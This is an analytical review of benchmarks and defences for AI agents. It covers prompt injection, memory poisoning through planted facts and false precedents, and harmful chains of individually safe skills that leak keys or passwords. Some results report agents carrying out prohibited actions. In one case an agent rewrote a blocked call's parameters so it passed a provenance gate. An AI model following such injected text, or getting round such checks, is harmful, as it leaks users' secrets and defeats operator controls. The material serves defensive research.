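The prohibition helped, but the models still carried out about a quarter of the prohibited actions and left out more than half of the authorized ones. The models had both the skill and the policy in context but used them badly, so missing information did not cause these failures. Better training might fix this.

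Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to judge whether skills were safe. Depending on the model, the judges approved 88% to 99% of the unmodified skills and rejected most of those with injections. But most of the judges kept rejecting the ambiguous skills even when the policy authorized the action, so giving a check more information doesn't ensure that it will use it correctly.

SkillInject's main lesson is that the same instruction can be right under one policy and wrong under another. It isn't a pure test of harmful combinations, because its threat model assumes an attacker wrote the extra instruction. The models it tested also date from before March 2026, but neither limitation affects the main lesson.

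### Missing information and weak detection

A check fails for lack of information when the same input could require different verdicts in different situations, because no check that reads only that input can always be right. If the input would require the same verdict in every situation, the check had enough information, and a better one could have succeeded.

| Failure | Did the check have the information it needed? | What would help |
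|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags a harmless question because it contains "ignore" | Yes | Training on harmless texts with such words |
| A filter misses an injection in unfamiliar wording | Yes | More varied training |
| A model makes a backup that its system prompt prohibits | Yes | Better training on following policies |
| A scanner passes the key loader and the web sender | No | Information about the other skill and the request |
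| PIGuard passes the note with the partner's address | No | The report's contents and the partner's permissions |

The over-defence that Li and Liu reduced by retraining was a case of weak detection, because the classifier flagged sentences that were harmless on any reading. The obviously harmful instructions in SkillInject also contain enough information to be recognised as harmful, yet GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3% of them and Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5%. This large difference suggests that there is still a lot of room for improvement.

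Sometimes the information is available but goes unread. In SkillInject, ambiguous instructions succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful code was in a separate script, compared with 53.8% when it was in the skill's main file. The model often ran the script without reading it first. A scanner that reads the skill's whole folder would have a better chance of catching the code, and it wouldn't need any information about other skills.

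Many real failures have both causes. An attacker may reword an injection to get past a filter and also rely on a harmless skill to send the data. The distinction is still useful because it shows where effort could help. More attack examples may help a scanner catch reworded injections, but they won't help it determine whether a skill that sends data to the web is safe to install next to a key-loading skill it has never checked.

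### Would it help to classify the whole context?

A classifier that read everything in the agent's context could detect combinations that a per-input check misses. PIGuard's input limit is far too small for this, but a larger model could do it. In the two-by-two case, its input would show that one skill reads secrets and the other sends data out, so it could block that pair and allow the other three.

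Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to 651 skills, both individually and in pairs. Every skill passed on its own, but the rule flagged more than a fifth of the pairs.

However, their audit suggested that most of the matches were false alarms. Seeing both skills is not enough to tell whether they will do harm, and even the agent's full context lacks some of the information a check would need.

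The context may not show what the user has the right to authorize. In the sales report example, none of the three texts shows whether the partner may have the customer list. Another company could have exactly the same texts and a partner who is entitled to the list, but a classifier that reads only the context has to give the same answer for both companies. PIGuard has the same problem on a smaller scale with a single note. Schmotz and colleagues relate the problem to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether a flow of information is appropriate by who shares what with whom and under what conditions. Some of those conditions may be in a contract or an access list that the agent never reads.

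The context also changes during the task. A classifier that reads it once, before the agent begins, can't examine skill instructions that the agent loads later. In the key leak, the harmful message doesn't exist until the model writes it. The classifier would have to run again before each action, which takes more time and creates more chances for false alarms.

Some effects never appear in the context. When a skill runs a script, the model usually receives only the output, so the context may not show which files the script copied or where it sent them. Effects can also carry over between sessions. When the debugging skill from the earlier example uploads the archive that the backup skill left behind, the context may not show anything about what the archive contains.

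Even a complete record of one run can fail to show whether a system leaked a secret. McLean notes that some security properties belong to the whole set of runs a system can produce, not to any single run. If a public output matches a secret input, the system may have copied the secret, or the match may be a coincidence. Telling which requires knowing what the output would have been with a different secret. One run is enough to show that an agent posted an API key in full. The problem matters more when an agent reveals something indirectly, for example by contacting a supplier only when a confidential budget has been approved.

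These limits apply to human reviewers too. An expert who reads one skill at a time, without knowing what else the agent has, faces the same two-by-two problem as PIGuard. A classifier that receives the proposed message, its recipient and a record of what that recipient may see could distinguish the permitted sales report from the leak. It might still make mistakes, but better training could then reduce them.

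## How did filters, hardened models and skill scanners do when tested?

If per-input checks have the limits described above, they should catch malicious text more often when it looks like an attack than when it looks ordinary. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard and three other filters on both kinds of attempt to plant false content in an agent's memory.

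### Planting a memory with and without a command

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless texts. In each attack, a user gives an agent an everyday task, and the agent reads a web page, email or file that contains the attacker's text. The attacker can't change the agent's memory directly or pose as the user. They ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the attacker's false content ended up in memory and, if it did, whether it influenced the agent in a later session.

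Strong-signal attacks have features that a filter could recognise. Some explicitly tell the agent to remember something, and some contain a command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes". Others repeat a claim several times so that the agent treats it as important when it condenses a long session into notes.

Weak-signal attacks contain no command to remember anything, and the agent saves them because they look useful:

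- A planted fact is a false statement presented as ordinary knowledge. For example, a guide to an office network might describe entering one's password again at an outside address as standard procedure.
- A false precedent is an invented record of a successful task. One of its steps might fetch a settings file from the attacker's server, and the agent repeats that step the next time it does a similar task.
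- A planted procedure resembles a false precedent, but the agent turns it into a new skill. Of the two agents, only Hermes creates skills by itself.

The table shows, in per cent, how often each attack got into memory and how often the agent acted on the content once it was there.

| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later used | Hermes: saved | Hermes: later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
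| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repetition | Strong | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| Planted fact | Weak | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Planted procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.33 | 61.67 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish. For planted facts, that share was about one in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes, although both agents used the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. The same ordinary-looking text can therefore be nearly harmless in one product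 and dangerous in another, and a filter that reads only the text cannot detect that difference.

### What the filters caught

The four filters differ in size and method. PIGuard is a small classifier. CommandSans, also small, removes instructions from the text an agent reads. DataFilter does something similar with an 8-billion-parameter model. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters to look for injections. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three of the filters to handle memory attacks. The table gives the results in per cent.

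| Filter | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| DataFilter | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| PromptArmor | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

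Every filter caught fewer weak-signal attacks than strong-signal ones, and the gap was large when filters weren't retrained. PIGuard caught 77.4% of injections in its developers' own tests but missed more than 80% of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

PIGuard raised false alarms on only 0.33% of the harmless texts in MPBench, but it mislabelled about 14% of ordinary harmless texts in Li and Liu's tests. MPBench's harmless texts were probably easier, so the false-alarm rate could be higher than 0.33% for an agent reading real email.

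Retraining more than doubled the share of weak-signal attacks that PIGuard caught, but it also caused many more false alarms. At the rates in the table, if an agent read 1,000 texts, ten of which were weak-signal attacks, the original PIGuard would catch about two of the attacks and raise three false alarms. The retrained version would catch about five and raise 53 false alarms.

PromptArmor caught 42.5% of weak-signal attacks with hardly any false alarms, so many of the texts must have contained some clue, perhaps an odd web address. Dash and colleagues' results therefore support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that these attacks can't be told apart from legitimate content by reading the text. PromptArmor may have had an unusual advantage, because it ran on Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote the attacks. The retrained PIGuard may also have learned to recognise that model's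 style, since the attacks all came from a few templates.

Still, more than half of the weak-signal attacks got past every version of every filter. Better-trained filters might catch some of these. But the text alone doesn't always show whether a planted fact is false. For example, that can depend on whether the address in the network guide belongs to the company's IT provider.

The filter test seems to have used only part of the benchmark. Nearly all the percentages fit a sample of 300 harmless texts and 300 attacks, 60 from each of five classes. If that is right, PIGuard caught 22 of 120 weak-signal attacks, and the test left out planted procedures, the class most like a skill. The test also measured only whether the filters recognised the texts, not whether an agent protected by a filter behaved better.

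Of the inputs in these tests, planted facts and false precedents are the most like the components of a harmful combination, but they are not harmless, because each is false and contains an address chosen by an attacker. In the sales report example, the note with the partner's address is true, and a manager asked the agent to save it. Such a note contains even fewer signs of an attack, so PIGuard would presumably flag notes like it less often than it flagged planted facts.

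### Hardened models and reminders in the prompt

The evidence on hardened models is mixed. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an agent using Meta SecAlign still saved the false memory in 49.07% of a set of email attacks. They measured how often the memory was saved, not how often it led to harm.

Meta SecAlign did better against more ordinary injections. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long computing tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, and hid instructions in the files and command output they read. The attacks included changing permissions, adding a login key for the attacker and installing an unsafe package. Across 400 combinations of task and attack, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.5% of the time against its Meta SecAlign version. For the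 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29.6% and 7.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues separately compared external guards with changes to what the agent's own model reads. The guards were Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, classifiers designed mainly to check the safety of chat messages. They checked each tool result before the agent read it, and the harness replaced anything they flagged with a placeholder. The table shows the average attack success rate in per cent.

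| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard | 44.0 |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8 |
| Rewriting tool results in neutral language | 41.9 |
| Marking where each tool result begins and ends | 25.7 |
| Telling the agent to follow only the user's task, and repeating this after every tool result | 14.3 |

A repeated reminder, which needs no extra model, worked far better than either guard, but its effect on useful work varied. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score for completed tasks on the benchmark rose by 42.4 percentage points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9.

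This comparison covers only 20 attacks, at most ten tasks and five models, most of them small or old. Nguyen and colleagues chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, which is why the undefended rate is 58.2%, compared with 19.6% across the full benchmark. For four of the five models, they tested the reminder and the other changes to the agent's input on only seven of the ten tasks, so the rows of the table don't cover quite the same cases. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the 30-point gap between the guards and the reminder, but smaller differences mean little.

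The absolute rates are also uncertain. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of 60 cases in which human reviewers found that the agent had complied with the attack, although the reviewers' sample deliberately included many difficult cases. And when the researchers took attacks that had worked in their simple harness and repeated them on Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again.

We can infer little about PIGuard from the guards' poor results, because its developers trained it specifically to detect injections. The reminder's success is more relevant to combinations, but it isn't encouraging, because the reminder, like the training of a hardened model, helps only when there is an injected instruction to ignore. A model that took the reminder literally might also stop using its skills. The benchmark didn't test this, because its agents had only a command line.

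### Chains of skills that each passed a scan

*CompoSkill*, from August 2026, tests both how often agents complete harmful chains of skills and how many of those chains skill scanners prevent. Its researchers defined 76 job roles in six fields, including health, finance, law and system administration. For each role, they installed popular ClawHub skills suited to everyday work, all of which had passed the platform's security checks. They then wrote one task per role for each of five harms:

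- leaking data
- tampering with the agent's memory
- gaining extra privileges
- misdirecting other agents
- using up resources

That makes 380 tasks, each in three variants. The clean variant has no attack. In the explicit variant, an injected instruction names the skills to use. In the implicit variant, an injected instruction describes the steps as ordinary business without naming any skills, so the agent has to choose them.

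In every harmful chain, a source skill reads something sensitive, an optional bridge skill reformats it, and a final skill sends it out, runs it or saves it. In one example, an agent checking whether some software is ready for release searches the web and finds an injected instruction to send the current settings to an outside audit team as a report. One skill reads the settings, which include database passwords. Another formats them as an audit report without removing the passwords, and an email skill sends the report to the attacker.

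The researchers ran the tasks on two agent platforms, Nanobot and OpenClaw, with four models. They counted a chain as complete only if the same sensitive material passed through every skill, and an attack as successful only if the final step caused the intended harm. They used a language model to judge the logs and checked its verdicts by hand. The table gives the rates in per cent for the implicit variant with three-skill chains.

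| Model | Nanobot: complete chain | Nanobot: harm | OpenClaw: complete chain | OpenClaw: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3 | 25.4 | 39.9 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 34.5 |

Agents formed more complete chains on Nanobot than on OpenClaw, but a smaller share of those chains ended in harm. With DeepSeek-V4, the share was 71% on Nanobot and 95% on OpenClaw, so the overall rates of harm were almost the same.

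Naming the skills in the instruction made little difference. The highest rate of complete chains for any one harm was 83.3% when the skills were named and 80.6% when they weren't. An attacker apparently doesn't need to know which skills are installed, as long as the agent can work out which ones fit the request.

### What the scanners removed

The researchers then screened Nanobot's skills with three scanners, one at a time, and removed every skill each one flagged. The task score measures how well the agent did its legitimate work, with a maximum of 1.

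| Scanner | Complete chains (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 0.69 |
| OpenClaw SkillsGuard | 36.8 | 0.72 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 40.8 | 0.67 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | 31.6 | 0.60 |

*CompoSkill* concludes that scanning single skills is the wrong tool for this risk, because at least half of the chains survived. But the scanners prevented between 35% and 50% of the chains, which is a considerable effect for a check that never examines combinations, and SkillsGuard did not impair the agent's legitimate work at all.

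The scanners may have broken chains without recognising the danger, because a chain breaks when any of its skills is removed, for whatever reason. If the researchers had also removed the same number of skills at random, the comparison would show how much of the drop came from detecting danger. SkillSpector's lower task score suggests that it removed some useful skills along with the risky ones.

The scanners removed skills that ClawHub had passed, so some of the original chains contained a skill that a second check would have rejected. Only the chains that formed after scanning, in 31.6% to 40.8% of runs, consisted entirely of skills that had passed both checks, so they are better evidence that harmless-looking skills can form a harmful chain.

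The scanner test was probably small too. All four rates fit whole numbers out of 76, which would be one run per role for a single harm. The 63.2% also matches LongCat-2.0's rate of complete chains for data leaks on Nanobot in the main test. If the scanner test used that model and harm, SkillSpector left 24 chains and Cisco's scanner left 31, a difference that could easily be chance. LongCat-2.0 leaked data in only 39.5% of the runs in the main test, so the rate of harm after scanning may have been well below the rate of complete chains.

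Scanners can do much better when the fault is inside a single package. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills on which scanners with fixed rules caught only 21% to 35% of the prompt injections and attempts to control the agent, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. A more capable detector would not have helped with most of the skills that Zhou and colleagues paired, about 98% of which the scanners passed, because those skills had no hidden fault to find.

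### Why three skills worked best

A chain with a bridge skill usually worked better than a direct hand-off from source to final skill. On Nanobot, adding a bridge raised the rate of complete chains from 64.9% to 80.6% for data leaks, and from 65.8% to 71.1% for gaining privileges. *CompoSkill* attributes this to the bridge making the work look routine. Emailing an audit report looks normal, even if the report contains passwords that would be suspicious to email on their own. The bridge also puts the data into a form that the final skill can use.

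Longer chains did worse. The researchers tried chains of two to six skills with DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot and averaged the attack success rate over the five harms:

| Skills in the chain | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 21.8 |

As the number of skills rose from three to six, each added skill cut the success rate by about 27% on average. This is roughly what we would expect if each extra step gave the agent another chance to fail or lose track of the data.

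The peak at three skills may be lower than measured here. In the main test, the same model on the same platform reached only 45.6% with three-skill chains, ten points less than in this experiment, so the two tests must have used different cases. Even at 45.6%, three skills would still do better than two or four. Studies that test only pairs, such as those by Wang and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, may therefore miss some of the most effective combinations.

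### The injected instruction in every attack

*CompoSkill* attributes the harm to the agent's linking of safe skills and describes prompt injection only as the way the attack arrives, but the leak in the software example needs both the linking and the injection. The injected instruction gives the agent its only reason to send the settings to anyone, and the agent might have no way to send the report without the email skill.

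The clean tasks used the same roles and skills without any injection, so they could have helped settle this. The researchers scored them only on how well the agent did its work and did not report how often a harmful chain formed. Frequent chains in the clean runs would have been strong evidence that the skills are dangerous by themselves. If chains almost never formed, the injection would look much more important than the paper suggests.

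An injection filter might therefore have stopped many of these attacks, but the researchers did not test one. It is hard to guess how many it would have stopped. The implicit instructions read like ordinary business requests, and PIGuard did poorly on ordinary-looking texts in MPBench. But they are still instructions in a web page or a file, which Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore. Its two versions cut the success of such attacks by 55% and 74% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. A fair test would run the same 380 tasks with PIGuard, a hardened model and a skill scanner, separately and together.

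### No direct test on harmless parts

We found no published test of PIGuard, StruQ or SecAlign on combinations without any injected text, though one may exist. Zhou and colleagues came closest, using pairs of harmless skills and plain requests, but they tested only skill scanners as defences. The claim that these filters and hardened models miss harmful combinations therefore rests on the logical argument and on tests of related problems. The argument is strong for PIGuard, which gives a text the same label whatever surrounds it. It is less conclusive for StruQ and SecAlign, because training changes a model in ways beyond the rule it is meant to learn.

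Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by rerunning the pairs that caused harm after a plain request, first with PIGuard reading every skill and tool result, and then with Meta SecAlign and the Llama model it was built from. If the argument is right, PIGuard would flag the harmful pairs no more often than harmless ones, and Meta SecAlign would cause about as much harm as the original Llama model.

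PIGuard might mistake a skill's ordinary instructions for an injection and so block some leaks by accident, along with a lot of legitimate work. Meta SecAlign might make things worse. Its training made the 70-billion-parameter model much better at completing tasks with tools, and an agent that makes fewer tool mistakes may also complete more harmful chains.

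## What can detect or block a harmful combination?

The information available to a check for harmful combinations depends on when it runs. A scanner can read every skill before installation, but it doesn't have the user's request or the data the agent will handle. The harness has both during a run, but it has to decide before the next tool call and may interrupt useful work.

### Checking the whole set of installed skills

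Wang and colleagues propose the simplest check, which applies their ten forbidden patterns to everything the user has installed. When the user adds a skill, the program combines its capabilities with those of the existing skills and looks for patterns that only the combined set matches. It blocks the installation if it finds one of the five patterns rated critical, such as credential theft, and gives a warning for the other five. A second mode lists the pairs of skills responsible, with the text or code behind each match, for a person to review.

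A user who already has the web sender and adds the key loader would get at least a warning, because the agent can now read files and send data. The check needs no language model and takes less than a millisecond, even with all 1,520 skills in the study. Because it checks all the skills together, it can also find patterns that need three skills. But it can't find anything outside the ten patterns, and every mistake in the capability labels carries over into its results.

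The fast check also reacts only to patterns that the old set did not match, and most sets would soon match the most common one, data exfiltration. In the study's sample, the program labelled 45.6% of skills as able to read files and 70.5% as able to send data. Five skills chosen at random would include both capabilities at least 95% of the time. Once a set included both, the fast check would never warn about data exfiltration again, whatever the user installed. The list of pairs would keep growing, but reviewing it would be tedious. For someone with 20 skills from the 651 that passed individually, each new skill would add four or five flagged pairs on average, and the audit suggests that most would be false alarms.

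The scanner that Gandhi and colleagues published in October 2026 looks for actual connections between skills:

1. It connects a skill that writes a file to any skill that reads the same file, and does the same for shared environment settings and for skills that call each other by name.
2. It connects skills that share no file but could still affect each other. For example, one may find targets that another acts on, or give a verdict that another relies on.
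3. A language model reads the skills and proposes connections that the program missed.
4. Seven rules search the resulting graph for danger, such as a path from sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.
5. The model then checks each suspicious path against the skills' own text, and the scanner drops any path without evidence for every step.

Step 1 should connect the backup and debugging skills, because the backup skill writes an archive to the folder from which the debugging skill uploads files. The rule about sensitive data would then flag the path.

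Gandhi and colleagues tested the scanner on 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, of which 668 were risky and 657 were not. They compared it with SkillsGuard, one of the scanners in *CompoSkill*'s test, and with a language model that read each whole set and gave a verdict.

| Method | Risky sets caught, out of 668 | False alarms, out of 657 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard, fixed rules | 551 | 71 |
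| SkillsGuard with a language model, more sensitive setting | 663 | 214 |
| Language model alone | 657 | 362 |

Even with access to all the skills, the language model alone flagged more than half of the harmless sets, so much of the scanner's accuracy seems to come from the graph and the demand for evidence. In a separate test on 267 risky sets, adding the model's proposed connections raised the share that the scanner caught from 54.7% to 99.2%. The final evidence check cut false alarms from 7.0% to 2.4% but also lowered the share caught to 95.4%.

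The benchmark results probably overstate how well the scanner works. Of the 668 risky sets, 401 come from SCR-Bench's trust-transfer part, in which one of the skills is harmful on its own. The connections in step 2 also closely resemble the benchmark's three mechanisms. Only ten of the harmless sets were pairs of ordinary published skills, and most of the rest were the benchmark's own controls.

### The false-alarm problem

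As with PIGuard, most of a scanner's alarms can be false if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 pairs, catching 99.6% of the risky ones and wrongly flagging 1.4% of the harmless ones. These are roughly the composite scanner's rates on the benchmark. If 4.05% of the pairs are risky, as in the lower projection by Wang and colleagues, about three-quarters of the flags will be correct. If only one pair in 1,000 is risky, the scanner will catch nearly all 100 risky pairs but raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only one flag in 15 will be correct.

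The composite scanner's false-alarm rate on real skills must be far below 1.4%. The 1,587 GitHub skills form over 1.2 million pairs, so a 1.4% rate would have produced more than 17,000 false alarms, which three analysts could hardly have reviewed by hand. Most pairs of skills probably have no connection for the scanner to examine.

False alarms matter more when a check blocks something. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 5% to 25% of the sampled matches for each critical pattern were real. If a check refused to install any skill that completed a critical pattern, most of its refusals would therefore be wrong.

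Even a correctly flagged combination doesn't always cause harm. One of the two combinations that the composite scanner found on GitHub links a skill that retrieves old conversations to one that posts on Slack. In test attacks with an instruction planted in an old conversation, GPT-5.2-Codex sent the unauthorized message in two of 12 runs and GLM-5 in seven of 12.

When the user has to decide how to respond to an alarm, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner suggests replacing a skill, editing it, or changing the agent's permissions. For 47 of 55 findings, these changes stopped the test attack in all three trials without breaking the legitimate task, but only two of the 55 involved combinations. Some of these changes are inconvenient. If the user withdraws a standing approval for shell commands, the agent may have to ask before running unrelated commands too. Telling the agent to ask for confirmation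 is easier, but the researchers consider it only a partial fix because injected text may persuade the agent not to ask.

No installation check would stop the sales report leak, since that combination has only one skill.

### Three ingredients that are dangerous together

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes checking for harmful combinations while the agent runs. It concerns agents that have access to untrusted content, private data and a way to send data outside. Each is useful alone, but an agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to send the private data out.

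The paper converts existing security benchmarks into matched variants to estimate how much risk comes from the combination itself. A standard measure of such an effect is the three-way interaction. Let *r* be the rate of harm with the ingredients in brackets, where U is untrusted content, P is private data and S is an outside destination:

I = r(U,P,S) − r(U,P) − r(U,S) − r(P,S) + r(U) + r(P) + r(S) − r(none)

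If the rate is 27% with all three ingredients and 1% in each of the other seven conditions, then I is 26 percentage points, and nearly all of the harm depends on all three being present. The same eight-condition design would test a skill, a memory and a request together.

The paper's defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, stores dangerous sets of capabilities as weighted links that can join more than two items, much like the arrows in Spera's graphs. When a proposed tool call would complete such a set, the defence looks for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. For example, it could remove a private field from a message and let the rest go out. This should preserve more useful work than refusing the entire call.

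CAPSPLIT-IB lowered the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18% across tasks from the AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn benchmarks. The paper also reports that it did better than defences that track the flow of data on tasks that depend on context.

That is a large reduction, but AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, where a hostile text gives the agent its harmful goal. In the key leak, the agent has private data and an outside destination but no untrusted content, so a rule that applies only when all three are present would miss it. A rule that needed only the first two would cover the leak, but also most of the emails an office agent sends.

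### Following a secret from a file to a message

Provenance tracking records where data came from and uses that record to decide where the data may go. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a provenance-tracking gate between the agent and its tools. The gate makes decisions using fixed rules, without a language model.

The earlier request to review a .env file and report only a pass or fail to an outside address, which limits on files and addresses could not secure, shows how such a gate works. Following AGATE's design, the run would go roughly like this:

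1. **Policy.** The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, has declared that data from the .env file may not leave the project.
2. **Label.** When the loader reads the file, AGATE records its path and stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of its contents. Each record also has the source and the session.
3. **Proposed call.** The model writes a message that contains the keys and calls the web sender.
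4. **Comparison.** Before the harness runs the call, AGATE checks the parts that would be sent and finds a fingerprint from the .env file.
5. **Block.** The policy forbids that source for that destination, so AGATE denies the call and records the reason.

If the model had written only "pass", AGATE would have found no match and the message would have gone out.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case where a maintenance guide leads an agent to copy a secret value from a file into an internet domain record that outsiders can read. Without AGATE, agents on both platforms tested tried to do this. The paper explains how AGATE's design would stop them but does not present this as a measured result.

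The same method could stop the sales report leak. The operator would declare that the weekly figures may go to the partner but the customer list may not. This supplies the fact missing from the skill, the memory and the request. But somebody has to write this policy and update it as partners and projects change.

AGATE also addresses authorization confusion. It accepts approval only from the operator or from an approval event in the harness, so a claim in a document or memory that the user has already agreed has no effect. Each approval covers one exact call, so the agent needs a new one if it changes the recipient. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. But an operator can also allow a tool in general, and AGATE then requires no separate approval. In the recruiting case, a general permission to update applicant records would have let the unauthorized change through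 unless another check caught it.

### Matching text or carrying a label

AGATE's comparison depends on the secret appearing in the message in a recognisable form. If the model summarises a confidential document, the summary may contain few of the original 12-character pieces.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach the restriction to the data instead. Each value carries a list of the destinations it may reach, and a value made from several others may reach only the destinations that all of them allow. Suppose an agent combines a contract, which may go only to a local folder, with a template, which may go anywhere:

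B(contract) = {local folder}

B(template) = {local folder, email, web}

B(summary) = B(contract) ∩ B(template) = {local folder}

The summary cannot be emailed, even if it repeats none of the contract's wording. A value can lose permissions as it passes from tool to tool but can never gain any. This rule would also have addressed the lost restrictions in the recruiting report that reached an outside partner.

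Labels create the opposite problem, because they can block harmless messages. In the configuration check, the word "pass" also depends on the contents of the .env file. A strict system would apply the file's restrictions to that word and block the only message the user wanted. The defence that Das and colleagues tested had much the same drawback, because it stopped all sending once the agent had read the inbox. A looser system would let "pass" through, but it would need some way to tell a harmless conclusion from a disguised secret.

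Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to data that visibly moves between tools, and assume that each tool's declared permissions are correct. Their claims do not cover a model that reads a secret and lets it influence a decision without copying it.

### What AGATE blocked

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attacks that they had run or reconstructed: 76 from incidents and earlier studies, 49 that tested ways of presenting an attack, and 28 that filled gaps in coverage. Some attacks have several steps and others only one. A record requires only an observed execution or refusal, so the corpus includes failed attacks.

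The researchers ran 12 business scenarios, such as refunds, messages and mailbox cleaning, on two agent platforms. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record problems, the agent made the call the attack was designed to cause in all 12 scenarios. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent made that call in two. The paper gives no overall blocking rate, and these results are the closest it comes to one.

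Those numbers can't show how much AGATE helped, because the two platforms differ in other ways. In these rounds, an instruction meant to bring the scenario's content into the agent's context reached OpenCode but not DeepSeek Harness, so some of the ten remaining attacks may have failed before AGATE had anything to block. Also, one of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was legitimate, because the message went to the right person.

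The other was a real failure, in which an agent tried to delete emails permanently because of a forged approval in its memory. AGATE denied the call because its contents matched an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the parameters, which then no longer matched the source, and the second call reached the simulated mailbox. AGATE's design includes a step that decodes disguised text before comparing it, but the reported results don't include that step.

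False blocks were common. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE denied at least one call, for a total of eight denials:

- five because the agent legitimately reused text from a file
- two because AGATE confused files with similar names
- one because the transfer really did break the configured policy

The agent may have found another way to finish some of these tasks, so this isn't a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues removed four other false denials by no longer scanning the descriptions that agents attach to their commands. The remaining problem is harder to fix because copying text from one place to another is a large part of office work.

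A gate also covers only the routes it can monitor. When the researchers narrowed an OpenClaw agent's ability to run commands, attacks that took effect through file reading rose from three to eight. If a skill's script reads and uploads a folder by itself, the tool call may contain neither the data nor the folder's name. AGATE would then miss the upload in the backup and debugging example unless the operator restricted the script in some other way.

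### Fixing the plan in advance

Another option is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and returns values for the program to use. A malicious web page may supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the program.

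For the configuration check, the program could read the .env file, ask the second model for a yes or no on whether the settings are complete, and post "pass" or "fail". The keys could not leak, because the program can post only those two messages. But a program that asked the second model for a short report and posted it could leak the keys. CaMeL therefore also restricts where each value may go, as provenance trackers do.

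Schmotz and colleagues object that such systems assume the user's request, or another trusted source, determines the agent's actions. Skills exist to supply steps that the user did not specify. If someone asks for the weekly sales report, the procedure is in the skill and the address is in memory, so a plan based on the request alone would lack both.

The planning model could instead read the relevant skills and memories before committing to a fixed plan. That would make skills usable again, but it would give their authors almost as much influence over the plan as the user has. Fixing the plan would also protect the agent only from texts that arrive later, not from a harmful combination of the texts it started with. For example, a planner that had read the reporting skill, the team notes and the colleague's request could write a plan that sends the customer list to the partner, and the system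 would carry it out.

Agents also load a skill's instructions only when they need them, which may be halfway through a task. The system would have to choose every skill at the start or make a new plan each time it loads one, and untrusted content could influence each new plan.

A less rigid version compares the agent's actions with what the request allows. Zhang and colleagues describe AuthGraph, which works out the permitted tools and data sources using only the request and the list of tools, then checks each proposed call against them. The objection about skills applies here too, because a step that comes only from a skill may look unauthorized.

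There is little comparative evidence on fixed plans. He et al. left them out of their tests of prompt-injection defences because a fair comparison would need tasks where both safety and usefulness depend on untrusted content.

### Models that judge the run

Rules about data can't settle every case, so some defences have a language model judge what the agent is about to do. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard that runs before each tool call. It reads the user's request, everything that has happened so far and the proposed call, and then answers three questions:

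- Is the request harmful?
- Is the call connected to an attack by a third party?
- Is the call safe?

This covers much more than the single text that PIGuard checks. But when a harmful combination involves no attacker, the correct answer to the first two questions is no, so the guard can detect the harm only through the third. It would have to recognise that a message contains more than the task requires, without any suspicious text to alert it.

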